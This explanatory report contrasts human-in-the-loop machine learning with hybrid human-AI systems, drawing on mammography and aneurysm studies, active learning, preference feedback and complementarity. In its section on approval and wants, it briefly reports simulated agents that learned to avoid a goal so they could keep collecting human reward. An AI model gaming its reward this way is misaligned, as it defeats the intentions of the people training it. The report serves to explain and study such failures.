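# Human-in-the-loop machine learning and hybrid human-AI systems: how their aims and measures of success differ

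## The basic terms: labels, models and joint work

Human-in-the-loop machine learning is a way of building and maintaining computer models with help from people, who label examples, rank outputs, demonstrate a task or correct mistakes. Its aim is a better model, and it succeeds when the model's score goes up. In hybrid intelligence, people and an AI system work on the same task to get results that neither could get alone, and they learn from each other as they go. It succeeds when they produce something better together. The two differ in what counts as success, though writers often treat them as one field because both involve a person and a machine.

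Radiology has examples of both. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) describes a competition to build software that finds aneurysms, weak bulging spots in the arteries of the brain. To provide the labels, more than 60 radiologists went through CT and MR scans from 18 sites on five continents and marked whether each scan showed an aneurysm, and where. Then 1,147 teams competed, and the nine with the highest-scoring algorithms shared $50,000.

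Radiologists in Sweden used the same skill to screen for breast cancer with help from an AI system. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination, as is standard. In the other group, an AI system sorted the examinations into those needing one radiologist and those needing two, and helped the radiologists look for tumours. The trial measured the accuracy of the screening as a whole, not of the software separately. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who had no cancer.

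### Labels, models and scores

The software in both cases is a model, a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules that somebody wrote. A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, such as "aneurysm" and "no aneurysm". Each training example pairs an input (here a scan) with a label, the answer that the model should learn to give. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Developers then score the model on labelled examples that it has not seen. The ground truth is the set of answers counted as correct in that scoring. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions used to score a model without any user present.

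Ground truth is often uncertain, because for many scans the only available reference is another doctor's opinion. According to *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, developers usually have a single reader label each image or, at best, take the majority vote of several. The same article cites a study of chest X-rays in which agreement between readers ranged from 0.24 to 0.63, depending on the finding, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Panels help, but in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, the majority votes of two panels of radiologists still frequently disagreed on several major findings. Discussion settled many of these disputes within two rounds. A model that scores 95% against labels of this kind therefore agrees with its labellers 95% of the time, but it may be right about more or fewer patients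 than that.

*Chest radiograph reading panel performance in a Bangladesh pneumococcal vaccine effectiveness study* has numbers small enough to show how the usual scores work. It evaluated human readers, but the arithmetic is the same for a classifier. A panel of readers judged 1,652 chest X-rays, and one expert's reading served as ground truth. The expert saw pneumonia of the relevant kind in 300 of them. The panel reported it in 281, and the expert agreed on 232 of those. That leaves 49 false alarms, 68 misses and 1,303 X-rays in which neither reported this pneumonia.

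| Score | What it measures | The panel's result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all cases judged correctly | (232 + 1,303) / 1,652 = 92.9% |
| Precision | Share of reported positives that are real | 232 / 281 = 82.6% |
| Recall (in medicine, sensitivity) | Share of real positives found | 232 / 300 = 77.3% |

Accuracy can be misleadingly high when the condition is uncommon. A reader who called all of these X-rays clear would have been right about 1,352 of them, an accuracy of 82%, but would have had a recall of zero. Which score matters most depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. In cancer screening, a missed case can lead to a death, so recall matters a great deal. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, studied the moderation of online comments and prioritized precision over recall, because moderators are often volunteers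 with little time for false alarms.

### Two senses of "human in the loop"

People use "human in the loop" both for a radiologist who labels scans and for a radiologist who consults a model's output while reading a patient's scan. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, illustrate this confusion with an annotator, who labels the cases a learning system selects because its predictions for them are least certain, and a manager, who can in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. The annotator's labels change how the model will treat later cases, while the manager's override changes one decision without changing the model.

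The meaning of "human in the loop" varies by field. In law, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) use it in *Humans in the Loop* for people who make decisions with algorithms, from drone strikes to cancer diagnosis. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) defines it only in this sense, as the practice of embedding human oversight in AI decision-making. Lai and colleagues observe that in research on human-AI collaboration, the phrase often refers to training in which a person's input improves the model. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) includes both senses: an operator supervises an automated process, and an email user who clicks "spam" helps to train the filter. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace the phrase to three sources: aviation, where the human has to prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises an action; and machine learning.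 They argue that the user of an AI agent, a program that carries out many steps by itself, now has all three roles. That user has to watch for harm and approve actions, and may also be supplying training data.

The distinction matters because doing one of these jobs well does not accomplish the other. *Humanwashing* (2026) accepts that learning from feedback is a real loop, since people respond to a model's outputs and the model improves, but says that nobody designs such loops to provide oversight. Collecting many careful labels does not stop a particular bad decision from going ahead. Similarly, a doctor's veto does not improve the model unless somebody records it and retrains the model.

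Many systems do this, which blurs the line in practice. *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (Andersen and Maalej, 2023) lists four designs for training, four for operation and two that can go with either. In one of the operating designs, a user corrects wrong predictions during ordinary work. In another, labels that arise during use go back into training, so a single correction can both fix the current output and change a later version of the model.

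People who handle a system's outputs in use may have the power to approve them or only to veto them. Baum and Laux call a person a "gate" if nothing happens until that person approves, and a "switch" if the system acts by default and the person may step in. They would reserve "in the loop" for gates and use "on the loop" for switches. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, instead choose the term according to who is in charge. They use "human-in-the-loop" if the AI decides and people guide or correct it, and "AI-in-the-loop" if a physician decides and the AI offers advice. Both proposals are sensible, but they classify systems by different criteria, and neither has replaced the loose usage.

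From here on, "human-in-the-loop machine learning" refers only to using human input to train a model. People who approve, correct or otherwise act on the outputs of a model in use are part of a joint system, meaning the people and AI working on a task, scored together. The case for using people to improve the model, which comes next, concerns training input. The cases for joint work and for judging the whole work setting concern people who use outputs, as do the questions of testing, joint results and measurement. The question of what to train a model for concerns both groups.

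### Augmentation and synergy

Judging a joint system requires three scores on the same task, for the human alone (H), the AI alone (A) and the two together (T). Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, define augmentation as the two together doing better than the human alone (T > H), and synergy as the two together doing better than either alone (T > max(H, A)). Many papers call synergy "complementarity" or "complementary performance".

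One experiment they discuss asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's prediction 69%. This is augmentation, because seeing the prediction raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but it is not synergy, because the AI alone was 4 points more accurate than the two together. When people overruled the AI, they were wrong more often than right. When the same design was used with photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%, which is synergy.

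Augmentation can be a good target. Vaccaro and colleagues point to work where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. Many studies can establish only augmentation. The Swedish screening trial had no group in which the AI alone read the mammograms, so its higher recall is evidence of augmentation but does not show whether there was synergy.

Even when all three results are available, whether they show synergy can depend on the measure used. *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* concerns strokes that are hard to see on MRI. Readers alone found 74.6% of them, the AI alone 94.1%, and readers with the AI 90.6%, so recall shows augmentation but not synergy. However, the AI alone raised a false alarm in half of the cases without a stroke, compared with only 16% for readers using it. Accuracy, calculated from the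 study's counts, was about 79% for readers alone, 80% for the AI alone and 88% for readers with the AI, so by this measure there was synergy.

The socio-technical system is the joint system plus the workflow, rules, colleagues and affected people around it. In the Swedish trial, that includes the rule for deciding which mammograms a second radiologist reads, and the women whose cancers were found between screening rounds. The trial introduced the AI tool and changed the rule at the same time, so its result reflects the whole arrangement and can't be attributed only to the AI's help with spotting tumours.

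### From symbiosis to hybrid intelligence

The goal of having people and computers think together is older than most of these terms. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) reported that he had tracked his working hours in 1957 and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, or converting other people's measurements into comparable form, and then saw the answer in seconds. He wanted computers to do this preparation while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results.

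Licklider contrasted this partnership with "semi-automatic" systems, which were meant to be fully automatic but fell short. Their human operators did the work that designers had found infeasible to automate, and were "there more to help than to be helped". That description fits a present-day data labeller rather well. His firmest prediction was that the partnership would outperform "man alone", which is augmentation. He also hoped for thinking beyond any human brain and data processing beyond any machine of his day, which comes closer to synergy. He saw the partnership as temporary, lasting until machines outdid the brain at most of its work. He guessed that this period might last 15 years, but said it could be 10 or 500.

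Machine-learning researchers began using people to teach models. In active learning, the system chooses which examples a person should label. Interactive machine learning lets people steer a model more closely, and it added usability to the evaluation alongside the model's scores. Natarajan and colleagues cite papers on it from 2001 onwards. In *Human-in-the-loop machine learning*, Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues (2023) sort such methods by who controls the learning. The system controls it in active learning, and subject experts control it in what the paper calls machine teaching. Interactive machine learning involves a closer exchange between people and the system.

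In the late 2010s, Licklider's ambition returned under the name hybrid intelligence. Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Intelligence*, defined the term as people and AI working together on complex goals, achieving better results than either could separately, and continuously learning from each other. They distinguished it from the most common uses of human-in-the-loop machine learning by requiring the gain to appear in the combined result. They call the combination a socio-technical system, which is roughly what this report calls a joint system. The hotel-review experiment fails their definition outright, and the synergy in the bird experiment would not be enough to meet it without mutual learning.

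Baum and Laux use "hybrid intelligence" more narrowly, only for cases where what the machine presents forms part of a person's judgement, as when a surgeon sees hidden structures through an augmented-reality overlay. They would call it "complementary intelligence" when a radiologist weighs an AI's flags against her own reading of a mammogram, whether or not the pair did better than either alone. Below, "hybrid intelligence" has the wider meaning given by Dellermann and colleagues.

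## The case for using people to improve the model

A radiologist who reads a scan helps one patient, while one who labels a scan for training helps a little with every scan the model later reads. Practitioners of human-in-the-loop machine learning therefore argue that, because expert time is scarce and models are cheap to run, an expert's hour does the most good when it is spent improving the model. If doctors label 10,000 scans at two minutes each, the work takes about 333 hours. If the finished model then reads a million scans, the labelling amounts to 1.2 seconds of a doctor's time per scan.

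Labelling data can still take a lot of time and money up front. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) cites an estimate that marking the words in a speech recording takes ten times as long as the recording itself, and marking the individual sounds takes 400 times as long as the recording, or nearly seven hours for one minute of speech. Manning's *Introduction to Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* gives the example of self-driving cars, which rely on thousands of hours that people spent identifying pedestrians and vehicles in sensor data. *Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning: A Macro-Micro Perspective* (Wang, Guo and Chen, 2022) calls the cost of hand-labelled data one of the key bottlenecks to large-scale use of machine learning. Much of the field's research therefore aims to improve the model more with each label.

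### Active learning

Active learning is meant to reduce the number of labels a model needs by choosing carefully which cases people label. People first label a small starting set, often picked at random, and developers train a first model on it. The developers then run this model over a large pool of unlabelled cases and use a selection rule to pick the cases whose labels should help most. An expert labels those, and the developers retrain the model on everything labelled so far. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

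The most common selection rule is uncertainty sampling. With two categories, it picks the case whose predicted probability is nearest to 0.5. Suppose a classifier gives three brain scans probabilities of 0.97, 0.80 and 0.55 of showing an aneurysm:

| Predicted probability | Distance from 0.5 | Chance that the model's best guess is wrong | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.47 | 3% | 0.19 |
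| 0.80 | 0.30 | 20% | 0.72 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 45% | 0.99 |

The system sends the scan at 0.55 to the radiologist. If the model's probabilities are about right, a label for the 0.97 scan would almost certainly confirm the existing guess, and retraining on it would change little. For the 0.55 scan, the two labels are almost equally likely, and either would help locate the boundary between the categories. Entropy, the last column, is a general measure of uncertainty: H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the predicted probability of category i. With two categories, the case with the highest entropy is always the one closest to 0.5, but entropy also works with more than two.

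Choosing which cases people label can, in the best case, greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Settles imagines cases arranged along a line, with every case below some threshold negative and every case above it positive. To find the threshold among 1,000 cases, a system can request the label of the middle one, discard the half whose labels follow from it, and repeat, which takes about ten labels. The number of labels needed for an error rate of ε grows with log(1/ε) under this method, compared with 1/ε for labels chosen at random. Settles stresses that real data are rarely this simple, since the example has one dimension, no noise and a perfect dividing line. The gain was smaller in his more realistic example, which involved sorting online posts about baseball from posts about hockey. A model trained on 30 posts chosen because the model was uncertain about them was right 81% of the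 time, compared with 73% for 30 posts chosen at random.

Uncertainty sampling has two well-known weaknesses. It can pick oddities that are hard to classify but resemble nothing else in the pool, so labelling them does little to improve the model on other cases. It can also waste labels on near-duplicates, because most projects label cases in batches and the most uncertain cases in a batch may be almost the same. Many systems therefore combine uncertainty with a rule that favours variety. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (McEwen, Zhang and Stowell, 2026) reviewed 164 studies, mostly about wildlife sound recordings and camera-trap photographs, and concluded that such combinations suit monitoring projects best.

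### Interactive machine learning and machine teaching

Interactive machine learning gives the person more of the initiative than active learning does. The user looks at the model's output, decides what is wrong and supplies a correction, and the model changes immediately. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes these updates as rapid, focused and incremental. It contrasts this process with a project in which machine-learning specialists grouped proteins by structure, met biochemists to hear which groups looked wrong, adjusted the settings and brought new groups to the next meeting. The specialists found this so slow that they developed algorithms that let people try many groupings in one sitting.

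In Crayons, an early interactive system, a user who wants to separate a hand from its background paints a few strokes on each. The system classifies every pixel and displays the result, and the user adds strokes where it went wrong, perhaps along the edges of the fingers. A person looking at the output can also catch cases where the model is confident but wrong, which uncertainty sampling tends to miss.

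The design of the interface affects how good the model becomes. In tests of CueFlik, a system for classifying images, users who saw only the best and worst matches trained significantly better models than users who saw the whole ranked list. Users who had an undo function and a history of earlier models trained better final models in the same amount of time.

People can also offer more than labels. Amershi and colleagues describe a study in which researchers showed participants paper mock-ups of an email sorter, invited free comments, and collected about 500 pieces of feedback. Some participants suggested other features of the emails to use, and some wanted to change how much weight a feature carried. Machine teaching tries to use this kind of knowledge. According to Natarajan and colleagues, it focuses on making the teacher more effective, while most research has tried to improve the learning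 algorithm. The teacher breaks a problem into parts and uses tools borrowed from programming, such as version control. Some related methods let an expert write if-then rules that constrain what the model learns from the data. Such rules are most useful where data are scarce but experts know a lot.

### Preference feedback

Many outputs have no single correct label. Two summaries of the same article can both be accurate, and a reader may find it hard to give either a mark out of ten but easy to say which is better. Developers can collect many such choices and use them to train a reward model, a separate model that gives each output a numerical score, r. The usual formula comes from a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model:

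P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that a grader prefers A is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if A's score is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the scores to make the graders' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the penalty is −ln P, where P is the probability that the reward model gave to the grader's actual choice. If A's score is 2 and B's is 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the grader picks A. When the grader picks B, the penalty is 1.31, and training moves the two scores towards each other.

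Developers then use reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, to adjust the main model so that its outputs score higher. Preference feedback fits the economic argument well because the reward model can score millions of outputs that no person has read, which lets a limited number of human choices guide a great deal of training.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change none of the predictions. A reward model trained this way can therefore rank two outputs, but its scores do not show whether either is good enough to use.

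### Corrections that become training data

People also produce labels while using a finished system, as when a clerk corrects the category on an invoice. The system stores the input, the model's output and the correction. Developers check these records, add them to the training data, retrain the model and test the new version before releasing it. Settles gives spam flags and film ratings as examples of labels that cost little or nothing. Corrections also help a model keep up with changes in the world, an advantage that *Closing the AI-Loop* claims for human feedback in general.

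Outputs that nobody corrects are difficult to interpret, because they may be right or the user may not have looked at them. If developers count every uncorrected output as correct, the model will learn to repeat the mistakes that users overlook. Having someone check a random sample of the uncorrected outputs is a sensible precaution.

### How developers score success

The basic score is accuracy, or precision and recall, on labelled cases held out of training. To see whether human effort is improving the model, researchers plot this score against the number of labels used, which gives a learning curve. They can use these curves to compare the accuracy of two methods at a fixed number of labels, or to compare how many labels each method needs to reach a fixed accuracy, which is called label efficiency.

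A single number can summarise the whole learning curve. Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, retrain a classifier after every 500 new labels and average its test accuracy over all the rounds. This average reflects how early a method learns as well as how accurate it is at the end, and it depends less on where the experimenter stopped.

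Developers also score the labels themselves. Two labellers will sometimes agree by chance, so Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this: κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two radiologists each call 90% of scans clear and agree on 90% of all scans. If they labelled at random in those proportions, they would agree on 82%, so kappa is only 0.44. The last measure is the money or time spent on each label.

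With these measures, scoring another model takes almost no effort once a test set exists. A team that wants to try fifty ideas in a month could not run a trial like the Swedish mammography study for each one. Anyone with the same data can also repeat the result, and researchers can link a difference in scores to a specific change. Werner and colleagues ran every experiment 20 times with the same type of classifier and varied only the training method or the choice of examples, so they could say with some confidence what caused a difference.

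However, experiments on active learning are cheap to run partly because most of them leave out the people. They start with a data set that is already labelled, hide the labels and reveal each one when the selection rule picks that example. This leaves out human labellers' fatigue, their disagreements and the extra time they need for a blurred photograph. McEwen and colleagues found that only 20 of the 66 studies about particular groups of species described active learning used in a real monitoring project.

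### Does choosing the examples save labels?

The evidence that active learning beats random selection is mixed. In the review by McEwen and colleagues, seven studies reported how many fewer labels active learning needed than random selection, and the average was 64% fewer. Werner and colleagues found that active learning raised average accuracy by only 1–4% over random selection on three sets of photographs.

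These results are less contradictory than they look. Learning curves flatten as labels accumulate, so a small gain in accuracy can require many more labels. Suppose random selection reaches 88% accuracy with 1,000 labels and 90% with 2,000. A method that reaches 90% with 1,000 labels is only two points more accurate than random selection with the same number of labels, but it needs half as many labels to reach 90%. Which figure better represents the gain depends on whether the project has a fixed labeling budget or a fixed accuracy target.

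The more damaging finding for active learning is that methods needing less computation did much better. Werner and colleagues also tried training on altered copies of the labelled images, and starting from a model that had already learned from other images or from the unlabelled ones. These methods raised the score by up to 60% when the images to label were chosen at random. Active learning takes more computation because it trains a new model in every round, which means 20 models for 10,000 labels bought 500 at a time. It still improved the score when added to the best combination of the other methods, so Werner and colleagues recommend it for the last few percentage points.

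It is also hard to know in advance which selection rule will work. Margin sampling, which picks cases where the model's two most likely categories are nearly tied, was among the few consistently good rules in experiments by Werner and colleagues. But in a study cited by McEwen and colleagues, which used long environmental sound recordings, it was the only one of seven rules that never beat random selection. *ALPET* (2025), which trained models to detect sentences that need a citation in smaller-language editions of Wikipedia, found that some rules beat random selection in particular cases, but found no evidence of a consistent advantage. In *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (2026), the better rules gave modest early gains on image data, and the methods' results converged as the number of labels grew. On one of its other data sets, random selection trailed throughout.

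Using fewer labels may not save time. Selection rules favor confusing cases, which are often the slowest for people to judge. If active learning cuts the number of labels by 64%, the time saving disappears once each chosen case takes about 2.8 times as long to label as a random one. Settles and his colleagues measured annotation times on four data sets and found that methods ignoring differences in these times may do no better than random selection.

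The chosen labels also can't serve as a fair test set. The rule selected them for being difficult, so a model scored on them will look worse than it is on ordinary cases. McEwen and colleagues therefore divide the expert budget in two, B = B_train + B_val, and argue that researchers should count both training and validation labels. If a project cuts its training labels from 1,000 to 400 but needs 500 validation labels either way, its total falls from 1,500 to 900, a reduction of 40% rather than 60%.

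Practitioners who have used active learning mostly remain in favour of it. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language processing. Of the 33 who described a recent project with human labellers, 28 would use active learning again. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the survey recruited partly by emailing 601 people who had published on active learning. Respondents also complained that they could not estimate the savings beforehand. Running random selection alongside for comparison would help, but it uses up some of the labels that the project hoped to save.

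The broader case for human labels still holds if selecting examples at random works almost as well as using a clever rule. The labels still improve the model, and the project can collect them with a simpler procedure.

### When labellers disagree

In the survey by Romberg and colleagues, users of active learning named hard cases as their biggest obstacle, followed by working with several labellers. Majority vote is the usual way to settle disagreements between labellers, and Wang, Guo and Chen describe a refinement that gives more weight to those with more skill or a better record.

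Better presentation can also prevent some labelling mistakes. Amershi and colleagues describe two studies in which people labelled emails and activities with different kinds of on-screen help. The labellers were most accurate when they saw enough context and the model's current prediction but were not told how uncertain the model was. However, labellers may simply accept the prediction they are shown, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that the model is right.

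These replies work well when there is a fact to find, such as whether an artery has an aneurysm, but less well for matters of taste or judgement. If half the graders strongly prefer a blunt answer and half a gentle one, the Bradley–Terry formula gives both answers the same score, just as it would if no grader had a preference. More votes make the estimate of an even split more precise, but they do not show which user wants which answer.

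### When approval differs from what people want

A grader's reaction is evidence about what people want, but training on it can still produce behaviour they don't want. In experiments that Amershi and colleagues describe, people taught simulated agents by giving them rewards, and they gave more positive rewards than negative ones. One task was to guide a simulated frog to water. The teachers gave positive rewards because they approved of the frog's progress, but reaching the water ended the task and the rewards. An algorithm that maximises total reward could therefore collect more by keeping the frog away from the water, and many such algorithms learned to avoid the goal.

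In another experiment, people taught a simulated agent to bake a cake. Although the instructions said that rewards were for what the agent had just done, participants rewarded objects they wanted it to pick up next, such as an empty bowl. An algorithm that treated those rewards as feedback on past actions would have reinforced the wrong behavior.

Researchers fixed the first problem with an algorithm that could learn from long-term human reward without avoiding the goal. They fixed the second by letting people give guidance about future actions, and the agent's learning improved significantly. Defenders of the model-centred approach can fairly say that these were faults in how the systems interpreted feedback, and that better models of human feedback fixed them.

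But researchers had to study people to find the faults. A reward model can predict graders' choices almost perfectly on held-out comparisons and still be a poor guide to what users need, if graders prefer confident-sounding answers to correct ones. Its accuracy score would not show the problem, because the same preference produced the test labels. Developers can reduce the gap between graders' choices and users' needs by giving graders more time, access to reference material or the results of following the model's advice. Each of these makes comparisons more expensive, which reduces the cost advantage that made preference feedback attractive.

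### What AI labels and what people still supply

Language models can now do almost every step of the labelling cycle. *From Selection to Generation* (2025) surveys systems in which language models select the cases to label, write new cases and assign the labels. A language model can also make the pairwise choices used to train a reward model. The formula stays the same, but the scores then reflect the language model's choices, which may not match those of the people it replaces.

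Some of the reduction in human labelling has also come from pretraining. Developers now usually start from a model already trained on a large body of data and adapt it to their task. One study cited by McEwen and colleagues found that pretrained models needed up to five times fewer labels in active learning than models without pretraining. An expert on bird calls, for example, now only has to teach a model to tell apart the species at a particular site, because the model has already learned what birdsong sounds like.

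Practitioners were slower to replace people than the research might suggest. In a survey that Romberg and colleagues ran between December 2024 and January 2025, 94% of the respondents who had ever lacked labelled data agreed that the shortage was still a limiting factor. Only 30% thought that training data written by generative AI was a viable solution for their own tasks. Respondents predicted the use of language models as labellers more often than any other trend, but the projects they described did not yet use them this way. The models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are better read as a starting point than as a description of practice at the end of 2026.

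Romberg and colleagues also cite research in which using language models as annotators led to incorrect statistical conclusions in more than a third of cases. A labeller that is usually right can still cause such errors if its mistakes lean in one direction, for example if it marks posts from one political group as hostile more often than identically worded posts from another. Extra labels from the same model would repeat the bias instead of averaging it out.

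The work left for people is mostly the difficult and expensive part. Experts judge ambiguous recordings and rare species, and they label languages and subjects for which existing models have seen little data. They also check the AI's output. For their own review, McEwen and colleagues used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help extract answers to 24 questions about the studies, then reviewed and verified all the information they reported. These checks matter most for the test set. If one AI system supplies both the training and test labels, a high score shows that the new model agrees with that system, including where the system is wrong.

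## The case for people and AI achieving more together

Labels can teach a model only about the data it will see. A radiologist who labels a scan teaches the model how she reads the image, but not what the patient told her that morning. The case for joint work is that this extra knowledge matters most when someone has to decide about a particular patient, and that an AI system can contribute information she would miss. Working on the same case, they may reach a better result than either would alone, and developers should score that joint result.

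### The three conditions for hybrid intelligence

Dellermann and colleagues define hybrid intelligence by three conditions: collective work, superior results and continuous learning. Work is collective if each side's actions depend on the other's. Their goals don't have to match, as when a person teaches a program adversarial tactics in a game. Learning must improve the people, the AI and the whole system.

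Dellermann and colleagues contrast hybrid systems with human-in-the-loop machine learning when they explain superior results, because a hybrid system's gain has to appear in the joint result, not only in the model. A labelling project can stop when the model passes its test, but a hybrid project's joint work has not yet begun at that stage.

The main example that Dellermann and colleagues give, DeepMind's program AlphaGo, fits their definition badly. AlphaGo played the board game Go against people rather than with them, and nobody measured how well they performed as a team. Learning did clearly go both ways. AlphaGo learned from the moves of human experts, became stronger than they were, and played moves that changed how professionals thought about the game. Zhou Ruiyang, a world champion, felt that "no move is impossible to play anymore".

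Requiring superior results separates hybrid systems from human-in-the-loop machine learning only if the requirement concerns who contributes while the task is being done. AlphaGo arguably could not have reached its level without human games, but that help came during training. If help during training were enough, a classifier trained on radiologists' labels would become hybrid as soon as it outperformed them, and the distinction between the two approaches would disappear.

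### Different information, abilities and errors

Dellermann and colleagues (2019) expect people and machines to achieve more together because people have intuition, creativity, empathy and an ability to handle exceptions, while machines are fast and consistent and follow the rules of probability. Lists of strengths like this go out of date quickly. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, offer an explanation that does not depend on which of them is better at what. People and AI only have to make different mistakes, which can happen because they have different information or process the same information differently.

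A radiologist can talk to the patient and read the medical record, while an image model has only the pixels. A driver-assistance system, on the other hand, may use laser measurements that the driver never sees. People and AI also differ in their abilities. People can learn a task from a few examples and draw on a general understanding of the world, while AI can process far more data and detect smaller variations. These advantages can offset each other, so a radiologist who knows more about a patient than the AI does may still reach a worse diagnosis if the AI makes better use of the information it has.

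Hemmer and colleagues use an example with 25 cases to show how much a team could gain when its members make different errors. Working separately, the AI gets 13 cases wrong and the person gets 15 wrong, and they are both wrong on five. The person is therefore right on eight of the cases the AI gets wrong. A team that always chose the correct answer when either member had it would make only five mistakes. Hemmer and colleagues call the eight cases the team's inherent potential.

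The remaining five cases make up the collaborative potential, because the team can solve them only by finding an answer that neither member had. For example, a doctor might suspect a malignant tumour while the AI reports no cancer. The team might correctly conclude that the tumour is benign by combining the patient's history with the regions of the scan that the AI relied on.

The same idea works for any measure of error. If a and h are the errors of the AI and the person on one case, and the AI is better overall, then:

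inherent potential = average of max(0, a − h)

collaborative potential = average of min(a, h)

The two add up to the AI's own average error, which is the most any team could remove. The split depends on how much the person's and the AI's mistakes overlap. If the person in the example had been wrong on all 13 cases the AI got wrong and on two others, both scores would be unchanged, but the inherent potential would be zero.

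Teams usually realise only part of the potential. In the example, the team correctly decides three of the eight cases that only the AI got wrong and three of the five that both members got wrong, but it makes mistakes on two that the AI had right. It ends with nine mistakes, a net gain over the AI alone of four out of a possible 13.

### House prices and distorted pictures

Hemmer and colleagues used an experiment on house prices to test the effect of giving people information that a model lacks. The model estimated the listing prices of 15 houses from their location, size and number of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants made their own estimate, saw the model's and then gave a final one. Of the 101 participants in the analysis, 48 also saw a photograph of each house, which the model never received.

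The model alone was off by $163,080 on average. Participants without photographs were off by $251,282 alone and $160,095 with the model, which was not a significant improvement on the model alone. Participants with photographs were off by $200,510 alone and $148,009 with the model, which was a significant improvement of 9% on the model alone. People who were considerably less accurate than the model could therefore still improve on its estimates, because the photographs gave them information it lacked. The photographs raised the inherent potential from about $43,000 to $62,000 per house, and participants who had them realised 45% of it, compared with 34% for those who did not.

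However, the researchers created this advantage by withholding the photographs, and a model that could read images might have removed it. An advantage in information lasts only as long as the model lacks that information. For example, a model can't use what a patient tells a doctor if nobody records it, but a hospital could start recording it.

A second experiment, with 144 participants, tested whether people do better with a model whose strengths differ from their own. Participants classified 15 distorted pictures of things such as dogs and cars, with advice from one of two models. Each model was wrong on four of the pictures. One had ordinary training, while the researchers had trained the other, the complementary model, to do well on pictures that people found hard. Participants were wrong about 30% of the time alone, 24.7% with the ordinary model and 14.6% with the complementary model.

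The two models scored the same, so the difference came from which pictures they got wrong. The complementary model mostly failed on pictures that people could classify themselves, and participants realised 89% of the inherent potential with it, compared with 58% with the ordinary model. Participants would have gained more if they had not overruled some of the model's correct answers.

The researchers chose the 15 pictures so that the models' scores would match. On the full test set, the complementary model was wrong 33.8% of the time and the ordinary one 26.7%. The experiment is good evidence that the overlap of errors matters, but it does not show that the complementary model would be better for ordinary use.

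Overlap between the person's and the AI's information also affects how long a joint advantage can last as AI improves. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses this mathematically, allowing for people who misuse the AI's advice. In its model, the two together can outperform each alone only if the AI becomes good enough to help before it becomes good enough to replace the person. When overlap is low, even a weak AI helps, and joint work stays best until the AI does better alone. More overlap narrows this range from both ends, because a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse and the AI becomes good enough to replace the person sooner.

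### When the AI is in the person's loop

In many existing systems a person is already in charge, and Natarajan and colleagues argue that these should be called "AI-in-the-loop" rather than "human-in-the-loop". In their example of a human-in-the-loop system, a video service takes feedback into account when someone flags an unsuitable video, but its algorithm still decides what to show. In their AI-in-the-loop example, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a painful knee, and an AI system warns that the patient has diabetes. The physician may keep the prescription because the pain is severe, or change it because the patient had not mentioned the diabetes. Without the AI, the physician would still be treating patients.

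Their term "human-in-the-loop" covers more than human-in-the-loop machine learning, since it also includes people who correct a system in use. The differences they describe still apply to both. Besides control, one difference is where bias enters. When the AI decides, bias comes mainly from historical data and from the people who teach the system. Some of these people may deliberately give bad advice, so the system has to estimate how credible its teachers are. When a person decides, faults in the data and model still matter, but so does how the person interprets the output. For example, a doctor may trust the AI mainly when it agrees with her.

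The other difference is evaluation. Accuracy, precision and recall suit a system that makes the decisions. When a physician makes them, Natarajan and colleagues want evaluators to measure how the system affects her and the goal of her work, such as the patient's health. They consider it essential to repeat the test with parts of the system removed, to see what each part contributes. They would also ask whether a task that people already perform needs AI.

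They sort tasks from six fields into those to automate and those to share. In medicine, they would automate the detection of early Alzheimer's disease from data such as MRI scans, but have a physician choose and adapt an AI-generated treatment plan. In logistics, they would automate forecasts of shipping costs, with a manager correcting mistakes, but leave the purchasing strategy to a person who uses the AI's estimates of stock.

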